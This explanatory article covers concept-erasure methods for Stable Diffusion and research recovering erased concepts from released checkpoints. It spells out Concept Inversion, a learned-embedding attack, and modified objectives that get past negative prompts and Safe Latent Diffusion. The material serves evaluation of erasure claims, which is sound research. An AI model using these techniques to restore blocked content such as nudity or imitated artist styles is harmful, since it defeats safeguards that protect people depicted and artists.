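# Recovering erased concepts from released image-generation models

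## What is an erased checkpoint, and what did its makers promise?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. A concept can be anything that a text prompt can name and a picture can show, such as nudity, Van Gogh's painting style, or a golf ball. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. In 2022 its developers released the model's weights, the roughly one billion numbers learned in training, for anyone to download.

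From 2023 on, several research groups took the public weights of version 1.4 (the original model), altered them to remove a concept, and published the altered file. Such a file is called an erased checkpoint, where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. One group promised that the concept was gone even for a user who had the file on their own computer. Other groups downloaded the files, tried to recover the concepts, and in many cases succeeded.

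The promise is easier to judge with some idea of how the model makes a picture.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts, as described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025). An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. The diffusion model itself, a network called the U-Net, uses those numbers to produce the latent. A 512 by 512 image holds about 786,000 numbers, and its latent holds about 16,000.

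Training starts from an image with a caption. The autoencoder compresses the image to a latent $z$, and the training program mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step and $a_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that $z_t$ is nearly clean at the first step and nearly pure noise at the last. The U-Net receives $z_t$, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and has to estimate the noise. Its estimate is the noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the squared error small on average over images, captions, steps and draws of noise:

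$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

A network trained to predict noise can also draw, because telling which part of a noisy grid is noise requires some knowledge of what the rest should look like. For a grid captioned "a photo of a golf ball", the rest should look round, white and dimpled. That knowledge is spread through the weights, with no single entry for golf balls to delete, which is why erasure is a research problem.

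To generate an image, the program starts from a latent of pure noise, uses the U-Net to predict the noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats the last two steps tens of times. The autoencoder then expands the result into a picture.

The prompt enters through the text encoder. Version 1 uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP splits the prompt into words and pieces of words, looks up a list of numbers for each piece in a fixed table, and processes the lists together so that each reflects its neighbours. The resulting lists are called text embeddings. The U-Net receives them only through its cross-attention layers. For each position in the emerging image, a cross-attention layer computes a query, compares it with a key computed from each word, and passes that position a blend of values from the words whose keys match best. The other layers,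 such as the self-attention layers that compare image positions with one another, do not use the text embeddings.

Breaking the link between a word and a picture is different from removing a model's ability to draw the picture. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method known as Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), illustrates this with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only when the word was there, while self-attention contributed in both cases. A good deal of the model's information about how a car looks is therefore in layers that don't take the prompt as input. An outsider who only types the word can't easily tell whether the link has been broken or the ability removed.

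One more piece of machinery matters, because much of erasure borrows it. Plain noise predictions tend to follow the prompt only loosely, so at each step the program asks for two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right)$$

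This is classifier-free guidance, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ is larger than 1. Suppose that for one number in the latent the U-Net predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At $\alpha = 7.5$, the value Gandikota and colleagues used when they compared image quality, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. The model can predict without a prompt because its developers dropped the caption from 10% of the training examples in the later stages, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published version 1. Reversing the sign of the difference pushes an image away from what the prompt describes, and ESD trains the U-Net to do this by itself whenever the prompt names the concept.

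Newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use transformers and a different training scheme, flow matching. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *EraseAnything* that these differences limit how well erasure methods built for Stable Diffusion 1.4 carry over.

### Filters, retraining and the case for a cheap edit

The developers of Stable Diffusion warned in the version 1 model card that the training data contain adult material and that the model is not fit for product use without further safety mechanisms. The project page of Gandikota and colleagues lists the wider concerns of 2023: deepfake pornography, artists suing over imitation of their styles, and trademarked symbols in the output.

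The first version of Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety filter that checked each finished image and blocked it if it looked explicit. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reverse-engineered the filter and found that it checked only for sexual content, not violence or gore. It was also poorly documented and easy to get around. Users who have the model's weights and code can also remove the filter entirely, because it is a separate piece of code that runs after the image is generated. According to the title of one August 2022 tutorial, this takes five seconds. Users can likewise turn off steering methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion, which adjust the guidance formula to push images away from unsafe content but leave the weights unchanged.

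The thorough alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, did this for version 2.0 in November 2022, training from scratch on images that had passed a nudity classifier at a strict setting. Gandikota and colleagues report that this took 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 years on a single graphics processor. However, they took that number from a version 1 card, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours under a heading that still refers to version 1. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but either would be too long to retrain the model for every objection.

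The retraining also didn't work very well. Gandikota and colleagues ran both versions on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, many of them without any explicit word. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0. The detector makes mistakes, and they noticed extra false alarms in one of its categories, so some of the 417 may be spurious. Still, a drop of a bit under half is small for a complete retraining. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) suggest one likely reason is that data filters miss a lot of what they should catch.

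In version 2.0, users also found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a game artist whose style they liked to imitate, no longer had the desired effect. Many assumed that Stability AI had purged the artists. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said it had not deliberately taken artists' works out of the data. He said it had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a text encoder trained on other data, in which artists and celebrities were much scarcer. If that is right, the style largely disappeared from the output because the model no longer linked the name to it. Mostaque also said that removing trained content from a model is difficult and adding it is much easier.

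Concept erasure was meant to provide the easy way of removing concepts that had been missing. ESD needs only the concept's name and no images. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) presents a rival method, concept ablation, which trains the model to respond to a prompt for "Grumpy Cat" as it would to one for "cat". The paper reports that this takes around five minutes per concept. Kumari and colleagues developed the method because they believe every creator should be able to opt out of a large model at any time, and nobody can retrain from scratch for each request.

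### What the makers released, and what they said about it

The ESD team published seven checkpoints, all made from version 1.4. The file list in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, from David Bau's lab at Northeastern University, has one with nudity erased and six with an art style erased: Van Gogh, Kelly McKernan, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng, Thomas Kinkade, and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. The six style files are type ESD-x, in which only the cross-attention weights change. The nudity file is type ESD-u, in which everything in the U-Net except cross-attention changes, on the reasoning that a prompt can lead to nudity without naming it. (Pham and colleagues, who tested the nudity file, describe it as ESD-x, but it is listed as ESD-u.) The team also made ten models for its experiments, each with an object class erased, but these are not on the list, and outsiders have had to rebuild them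 with the team's training scripts.

Each of the seven files contains only a U-Net, so the user takes the autoencoder and text encoder from the original model. With an ESD checkpoint, the words "Van Gogh" therefore produce the same embedding as before, and only the U-Net's response to it differs.

Kumari and colleagues also announced code, data and models for concept ablation. Their experiments covered four characters or individual animals (Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2), four painters' styles (Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski), and eight pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorised from its training data. Other methods followed quickly, and by 19 September 2023 Pham and colleagues had counted seven for suppressing concepts in Stable Diffusion. Five alter the model's weights, and the other two only steer generation.

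The two teams made very different promises. In the abstract of the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues write that, because the method removes concepts permanently, "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the introduction they add that this makes the model "safe to distribute". The version they published at a computer vision conference that October keeps the sentence in the abstract. Elsewhere they were more careful, writing in the same introduction that users cannot "easily" circumvent the erasure and on the project page that it is "not easy to circumvent".

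On I2P, the makers' nudity checkpoint reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, far below the 417 from the retrained version 2.0. To test style erasure, they showed 13 people five real works by an artist and one further image, and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made it. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21, fairly close to the 3.85 for genuine works, while images from the erased models averaged 1.12. Objects were harder to erase. An image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures on average, down from 78.2%, but it still recognised churches 54.2% of the time, and the makers acknowledge that erasing "church" sometimes removed little more than the crosses.

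These are good results, but the testers got all of them by typing prompts and used the weights only to generate pictures. The promise about users who hold the weights therefore rested on the argument that a filter is a separate part that a user can remove, whereas an erased checkpoint has no such part. That is true, and it rules out the five-second trick, but an unusual input or a little more training might still produce the concept.

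Kumari and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in March 2023, acknowledge similar limits in their own method. They report that after they ablated Van Gogh, a prompt containing the title of his *Starry Night* still produced the painting. They state that a user with full access to the weights can reintroduce an ablated concept. They do not rule out that someone without the weights could find a working prompt by repeated search, though they expect that to be much harder.

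The 2023 checkpoints offered very little protection, because the original model is free to download. Anybody who wants a fake Van Gogh, or something more harmful, can use version 1.4 instead of the erased copy. The checkpoints were useful as a trial run for a developer who might one day erase a concept before release, publish only the erased model, and need the promise to hold.

Publishing the files let outsiders test the promise. When a model runs behind a company's website, an outsider sees only the images that come back after any filtering, and can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from something around it. With a checkpoint, the outsider can generate as many images as they like and calculate exactly how a small change in the input would shift the noise prediction, which guides the search for weak spots. The original model is also public, so the outsider can run both models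 with the same prompt and starting noise and compare the results. Pham and colleagues used the checkpoints released by each method's creators wherever these existed, so those results can't be blamed on a faulty reimplementation. A single reliable counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that an erasure "cannot be circumvented".

### Typing, feeding in embeddings, changing weights

The strength of a counterexample depends on what the attacker had to do to get it. The weakest attacker can only type prompts, as any user of a website can. The prompt may be ordinary English or gibberish assembled by a search program, but it consists of pieces from the text encoder's fixed vocabulary.

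An attacker with embedding access can give the model a list of numbers, called an embedding, in place of a word. Words correspond to a limited set of points in the space of possible embeddings, but the attacker can choose any point, including those that match no word. Hobbyists routinely use the same kind of access, loading learned embeddings to make Stable Diffusion draw a particular pet or object.

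With weight access, the attacker can train the checkpoint further, for example on pictures of the erased concept.

Papers differ in the access they assume an attacker has. *DSS* (2026), a paper on a defence applied during image generation, assumes an attacker who may optimise both prompts and embeddings but cannot modify the model. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests typed prompts and learned embeddings separately. It learns the embeddings either on the erased model itself or, for cases where the erased weights are unavailable, on a standard model of the same design before transferring them to the erased one. Kim and Qi sort attacks by whether they need access to the diffusion model's internals, and consider such access rare in the real world. That is probably right for commercial services but plainly wrong for a checkpoint on a public download page, because anyone can download the weights.

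What an attacker can see is separate from what they can alter. An attacker may use the full weights to find a prompt that anyone could type, which is worse for the defender than an attack that works only on the attacker's own machine. An attack that ends in a prompt therefore counts as a prompt attack, however much the attacker needed to know to find it.

Whether an attacker should be allowed to change the weights is contested. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights, knows the erasure method, and has a few example images and a fair amount of computing power, but may not modify the model. They exclude fine-tuning because they consider it a "trivial" way to un-erase a concept. They have a point, since enough pictures of golf balls could presumably teach the concept to a model that had never seen one, and success would then be little evidence of whether the erasure had worked.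 But the number of pictures and amount of training required are still informative. The sentence in the ESD abstract also makes no exception for fine-tuning, which any user with the weights can do.

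## How do the erasure methods change the model?

Erasing a style such as Van Gogh's requires choosing what the model should draw when a prompt names it. ESD trains the model to steer away from the style. Concept ablation trains it to draw an ordinary painting instead. UCE calculates new weights by solving an equation, without training. All three use what the original model has already learned about the concept, so none of them needs a collection of paintings or photographs.

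### ESD: a frozen copy as teacher

ESD starts with two copies of the original model. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher, while training changes the other. Gandikota and colleagues wanted to make an image less likely the better it matches the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights, $\theta$ for the weights in training, $c$ for the concept's name and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. The denominator is large for an image that is plainly a Van Gogh, so such images become rare.

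Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly. A noise prediction does, however, indicate which small changes would make an image more probable, and with Bayes' rule the formula becomes a target for the noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

The target is the prediction without a prompt, minus $\eta$ times the difference that the concept's name makes. In the earlier example, the U-Net predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, so at $\eta = 1$ the trained copy should predict 0.10 with the prompt. Guidance then widens the gap during generation. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.20, the guided prediction at $\alpha = 7.5$ is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods,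 describes ESD as mapping the concept to a blank prompt, but that would be $\eta = 0$. At $\eta = 1$ the target and the original prediction for the concept lie on opposite sides of the blank-prompt prediction.

Training repeats the same steps 1,000 times. The copy being trained partly denoises an image, using the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once without it. The program combines the two predictions into a target and slightly adjusts the weights of the copy being trained so that its prediction moves closer to the target.

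The choice of which weights to change affects what the model loses. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* compares two versions of its method, ESD. ESD-u changes only weights outside cross-attention, and using it to erase Van Gogh's style also weakened other painters' styles. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, and it removed his style mainly when the prompt named him. The paper therefore uses ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, because ESD-u removed more nudity from images generated with the I2P prompts.

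A larger $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. In the makers' nudity test, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of the nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ten ordinary objects by 7%. Setting $\eta = 10$ removed 92% of the cases and lowered accuracy by 34%. Even at $\eta = 1$, erasing one object class cut recognition of the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2% on average.

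Most of the test prompts that ESD's makers used for objects and styles contained the erased name. In one test of paraphrases, they erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average. They report similar results when they erased the name and used the paraphrases as prompts. They take this as a sign that ESD responds to meaning rather than to particular words. That is a fair reading, but the erased models still drew the tower about half as often as the original did.

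### Concept ablation: a broader answer to the same prompt

Kumari and colleagues first trained the model to do badly on the concept they wanted to remove, but longer training gave noisy images and damaged related concepts. They concluded that the user should name a replacement. They call the concept to remove, such as Grumpy Cat, the target concept, and the broader concept that replaces it, such as cat, the anchor concept.

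To build the training set, they had ChatGPT write 200 captions containing "cat", generated 1,000 images from them with the original model, and replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions. Each example then has an image of an ordinary cat, its anchor prompt $c$ and a target prompt $c^*$. The model-based loss compares the model's two responses to the same noisy image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t \left\lVert \text{sg}\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\right) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*, t)\right\rVert\right]$$

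The factor $w_t$ weights the steps, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the anchor prediction as fixed and adjusts only the target prediction. The derivation requires a frozen copy of the model as the teacher, as in ESD. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues instead use the model being trained as its own teacher, assuming that its prediction for "cat" hardly changes.

The noise-based loss drops the teacher. It shows the model the picture of an ordinary cat with the caption "Grumpy Cat" and applies the standard training objective:

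$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t \left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*, t)\right\rVert\right]$$

Both versions can add ordinary training on the anchor images, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the model must still be able to generate cats. The model-based loss converged faster and did as well or better, notably on Nemo, so the later experiments used it. About 100 training steps were enough, so the method takes no more than five minutes per concept.

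*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (March 2023) also compared editing three parts of the model: the cross-attention weights, the whole U-Net, or only the text embedding of the target's name. Editing only the embedding worked about as well as editing cross-attention, and sometimes better, when the name was spelled correctly. When the name was slightly misspelt, the model with the edited embedding drew the ablated character again, but the model with edited cross-attention did not. The misspelt name probably splits into other word pieces, which the edit had not changed, and the unchanged U-Net responded to them as before. This was early evidence, from the paper that introduced the method, that an erasure could look complete on the right spelling and fail on a typo.

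Their evidence is otherwise good for the kinds of concepts they tested. For each concept, they generated 200 images from ten prompts and used CLIP to check whether each image looked more like the target or the anchor. On the eight memorised pictures, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. They did not test nudity or whole object classes such as "church".

### UCE: solving for the weights

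Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, took advantage of a simple fact about cross-attention. It computes keys and values from text embeddings by multiplying each embedding by a matrix, $W_k$ for keys and $W_v$ for values. To change what a name does, one can look for a new matrix $W$ that sends the name's embedding somewhere else:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_{i}^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\rVert_2^2$$

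$E$ is the list of concepts to erase and $P$ is the list to preserve. Each erased embedding $c_i$ should give the output that its replacement $c_i^*$ gave before the edit. For an artist the replacement is something like "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. Each preserved embedding should give the same output as before. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so a formula gives the best $W$ directly and the edit takes under a minute.

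To see the trade-off, suppose an embedding has two numbers and the old matrix is (3, 1). "Van Gogh" is (1, 0), with output 3, and "art" is (0, 1), with output 1. Changing Van Gogh's output to 1 while keeping art's at 1 gives the new matrix (1, 1). If "Monet" is (0.8, 0.6), its output falls from 3.0 to 1.4, even though the edit didn't target Monet. Adding Monet to the preserve list brings its output back up to 2.2, but Van Gogh's rises to 1.64, so the erasure is weaker. Real embeddings have far more room, but it is still limited. With 1,000 artists split between the erase and preserve lists, UCE could erase 100 before image quality suffered, and quality collapsed at 500.

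On the ten object classes from the ESD paper, UCE erased objects better than ESD-u. A classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of UCE's images, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. UCE brought the rate for churches down to 8.4%, and it did not harm the other classes. These tests used only the class names, not synonyms. UCE was less effective against nudity, reducing it by 49% on I2P, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same comparison. The 64% is well short of the 83% in the ESD paper, so comparing numbers across papers requires caution, even when they come from one lab.

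*Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on UCE by adding to the objective a third term that guarantees the formula has a solution. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes UCE as a baseline because it needs no retraining and does not depend on a particular architecture.

### Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and MACE

Another method is to train the U-Net to reduce the cross-attention from image positions to the concept's words. In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds. Most of their evidence is images. Their only quantitative measure, the Memorization Score, comes from learning a new embedding for images of the concept and measuring how close it is to the concept's name. For Van Gogh, the score fell from 0.916 to 0.684. A lower score means the learned embedding is further from the name, but the model might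 still generate the style from that embedding. Zhang and colleagues knew that a learned embedding could recover a concept, and rejected deleting words from the vocabulary for that reason.

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) uses techniques from continual learning, the study of how networks learn new tasks without losing old ones. The method trains the model to produce substitute images for the concept's name, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for everything else, and retrains the model on images of other concepts that it generated earlier. On I2P, the resulting model produced less nudity than the original, but more than a model erased with ESD. The remaining cases came mostly from prompts that didn't mention nudity but referred to artists or figures associated with it. Heng and Soh conclude that the method suits specific concepts better than diffuse ones.

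Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, noticed that the text encoder mixes information about a name into the words around it. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore first uses a UCE-style formula to remove this information from the neighbouring words. It then trains one small LoRA add-on per concept to suppress attention to the name itself, and merges the add-ons with a second formula. MACE scaled to 100 concepts, and according to Kim and Qi, a related method, EMCID, has since erased more than 1,000.

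### Steering instead of editing

Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion leave every weight as it was. With a negative prompt, the user names what the picture should not contain, and the program puts the prediction for that text where the guidance formula normally has the prediction without a prompt. Each step then moves away from the unwanted thing. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a separate correction $\gamma$:

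$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\right)$$

The correction points towards a fixed description of unsafe content, so subtracting it moves the image away from that content. It is calculated separately for each number, and is zero wherever the user's prompt is already clear of the unsafe direction by a set margin. It is also zero during the first few steps, to preserve the image's composition.

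Safe Latent Diffusion's steering works quite well. In the ESD paper, two image classifiers together scored the sexual prompts of I2P at 0.35 for the original model, 0.14 for Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting, 0.06 at its maximum and 0.16 for ESD-u. ESD's advantage over Safe Latent Diffusion on nudity was therefore mostly that its change is part of the model file. ESD also removed artists' styles more thoroughly. Human raters scored resemblance to the artist at 1.12 out of 5 for ESD-x images, 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for negative prompts.

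### Names, synonyms and the prompts nobody tried

Pham and colleagues object that the makers evaluated their models on a narrow set of inputs, namely the original wording and related prompts. Lu and colleagues tested a little more broadly than most. They erased ten common classes, such as airplane, bird and cat, one at a time, and tested each model on the class name, three synonyms and the other nine classes. They also counted the exposed body parts that a detector found in images generated from the I2P prompts.

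| Method | Erased class, by name | Erased class, by synonym | Other classes | Body parts detected on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 743 |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% | 315 |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% | 123 |
| Concept ablation | 98.3% | 83.4% | 98.6% | 838 |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% | 182 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.0% | 82.6% | 96.7% | 424 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 84.1% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 212 |
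| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% | 111 |

The percentages give the share of images that CLIP assigned to the class in question, so lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the third. UCE beat ESD-u when the prompt used the class name but did worse when it used a synonym. Concept ablation and Forget-Me-Not barely erased anything, and the model produced more nudity after concept ablation than before.

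Lu and colleagues' comparison calls for caution because they ran the rival methods themselves and their own method performed best. Their results also differ from those of Pham and colleagues, who used plain prompts for the ten object classes from the ESD paper and found that concept ablation cut recognition to 0.04% and Forget-Me-Not cut it to 3.9%. The two teams used different objects and classifiers, so both could be right about their own tests.

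The synonyms, the I2P prompts from real users, and the chatbot captions are all ordinary English. The tests in the table included no gibberish prompts or learned embeddings.

### Van Gogh, erased twice

ESD-x, one of the two main training methods, needs only Van Gogh's name to erase his style. The frozen model predicts noise with and without "Van Gogh" in the prompt, and the difference between the two predictions contains the style. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified such differences tenfold and decoded them into images, the characteristic patterns were visible. Training then adjusts the cross-attention weights until the name pushes the image away from the style.

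Concept ablation also needs a concept to replace the erased one. Kumari and colleagues collected 200 captions for paintings, generated images from them with the original model, and added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh" to the captions. Training adjusts the cross-attention weights until a request for olive trees in his style gives the same noise prediction as a request for a painting of olive trees. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the original model predicts 0.20 with no prompt, 0.27 for a plain painting and 0.30 for a Van Gogh. ESD-x trains toward 0.10, and concept ablation toward 0.27. A successful ablation should therefore produce an ordinary painting of olive trees, whereas ESD-x steers away from Van Gogh's style without specifying a replacement.

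The evidence for both is thin for Van Gogh, although he is the most famous name in the papers. Human raters in the ESD study judged five modern styles, but not his. For him the study reports only how much the images changed, on a scale of visual difference (LPIPS) where 0 means identical. Images in his style differed from the original model's versions by 0.35, and images in other styles by 0.23. That is one of the narrower gaps in the study's table. For the series *Ajin: Demi-Human* the figures were 0.46 and 0.15.

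In the ablation study, all ten Van Gogh test prompts contain his name, but the prompt that still produced *The Starry Night* gave only the title. Kumari and colleagues could fix this by ablating the painting separately. A variant that trains on images of the target instead of the anchor also removed famous paintings, but it did worse on characters such as Grumpy Cat. Conversely, when the ESD team erased *The Starry Night* alone, the model kept Van Gogh's style. The model can evidently generate the painting and the style by separate routes, so after one is erased, the model can still produce the other.

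The version of each method that its developers preferred for erasing styles changes only cross-attention weights. The rest of the U-Net is identical to that of the original model, which generated Van Gogh-style images when prompted.

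## Can a learned embedding bring the concept back without changing the weights?

ESD-x changes how the U-Net responds to the embedding for "Van Gogh", but some other embedding, perhaps one that matches no word, might still produce his style. In 2023 Pham and colleagues searched for such embeddings against seven erasure methods: ESD, UCE, concept ablation, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. Their search, which they called Concept Inversion, brought back suppressed concepts with all seven.

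The attacker has the weights and a few example pictures but is not allowed to change the model. To search for each embedding, Pham and colleagues used one data-centre GPU and 6 pictures of a painting style, 30 of an object or 25 of a celebrity.

### Learning a new word from pictures

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced the underlying technique, textual inversion, for a harmless purpose. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, they wanted image generators to draw things that are hard to put into words, such as the exact pattern on somebody's teapot. Given three to five pictures of the teapot, the method adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and searches for an embedding that makes the model draw the teapot whenever a prompt contains that word.

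The search reuses the model's original training procedure, except that it adjusts only the made-up word's embedding and leaves the weights alone. The program adds noise to one of the pictures, puts the made-up word into a neutral caption, along the lines of "a photo of" the word, and changes the embedding slightly so that the U-Net predicts the noise better. It then moves on to another picture and another draw of noise. The objective is

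$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $v$ is the embedding of the made-up word and $c_*$ is the encoded caption that contains it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $v$ has 768 numbers, compared with roughly a billion in the weights. Gal and colleagues found that a single embedding was enough to capture quite varied objects and styles, and that users could combine the new word with ordinary ones to place their teapot in a new scene.

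Concept Inversion applies the same procedure to an erased checkpoint. Pham and colleagues could use textual inversion unmodified against ESD, UCE, concept ablation, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia, because each of these methods produces an ordinary Stable Diffusion model with somewhat different weights. The attacker uses those weights as $\theta$ and runs the search on pictures of the erased concept. Suppose the true noise for one number in the latent of a noisy Van Gogh is 0.30, and the erased U-Net predicts 0.10 when the caption names him. The search replaces his name with a new embedding and adjusts it to move the prediction back towards 0.30.

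Textual inversion could in principle make a model generate a concept it never learned, in which case success would be weak evidence about whether the erasure worked. Pham and colleagues found in two checks that the technique works significantly worse for concepts that were scarce or missing in the training data.

### Why steering needed a different objective

Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion leave the weights alone, so plain textual inversion on such a model only learns a second name for something the model can already draw. The steering then acts on the second name as well. With a negative prompt for the concept $c$, the guided prediction for the new word is

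$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\right)$$

In the running example, the original model predicts 0.30 for Van Gogh, and ordinary guidance at $\alpha = 7.5$ raises this to 0.95. If the new word has learned to mean "Van Gogh", it also gives 0.30, so the difference in the brackets is zero and the guided prediction is only 0.30. Pham and colleagues report that plain textual inversion did not get past negative prompts in their experiments.

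They therefore changed the target. The new objective makes the steered prediction for the new word match the prediction that the same model would give for the concept's name with no negative prompt:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\right)\right)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

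Here $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the ordinary guided prediction, 0.95 in the example. To reach 0.95, the new word has to give a prediction of about 0.387, because 0.30 + 7.5 × 0.087 is roughly 0.95. The embedding has to overshoot, in other words, and stand for something more like Van Gogh than his own name does. (The October 2023 preprint by Pham and colleagues misprints this formula with $c$ in place of $c_*$, which removes the new word from it altogether. The conference version has the right one.)

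Safe Latent Diffusion was harder to get around because its correction has a memory. Schramowski and colleagues keep a running average $\nu$ of past corrections and add part of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\gamma_t$$

The description of the unwanted content is $c_S$, the factor $\mu$ sets the correction's strength for each number in the latent, and $s_m$ and $\beta_m$ control how strongly and how long past corrections carry over. In both formulas, $t$ counts the steps in the order the program runs them. The correction at each step depends on the corrections at all earlier steps, and storing them all during the search would take too much memory, so Pham and colleagues calculated the correction only at evenly spaced steps. They found that more memory allowed a closer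 approximation and a stronger attack, so an attacker with more memory would probably do better.

For released models, the attacks on steering are the least important part of the study, because users can switch the steering off. They matter more for a website that runs the steering on its own computers but lets customers load their own embeddings.

### Styles, objects and celebrities

Pham and colleagues used the ESD team's files for painting styles and nudity, and these results are the most direct test of that team's promise to users who hold the weights. For most other tests, they trained the erased models themselves, using or adapting public code. The published Forget-Me-Not script covered only celebrities, so for other concepts they adjusted the training until the erasure seemed to work. A weak result for Forget-Me-Not could therefore be partly due to how they trained it.

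For styles, 50 people each rated 96 images, comparing them with an artist's real works on the 1-to-5 scale that the ESD team had used. Images from the erased models averaged 1.31 when the prompt named the artist and 3.85 (3.7 in the preprint) when the learned embedding replaced the name. Scores rose from 1.47 to 3.84 for concept ablation, from 1.43 to 3.66 for Forget-Me-Not and from 1.12 to 3.55 for Selective Amnesia. The study lists six styles but names Tyler Edlin twice. One entry is probably Kilian Eng, for whom the ESD team had released a checkpoint.

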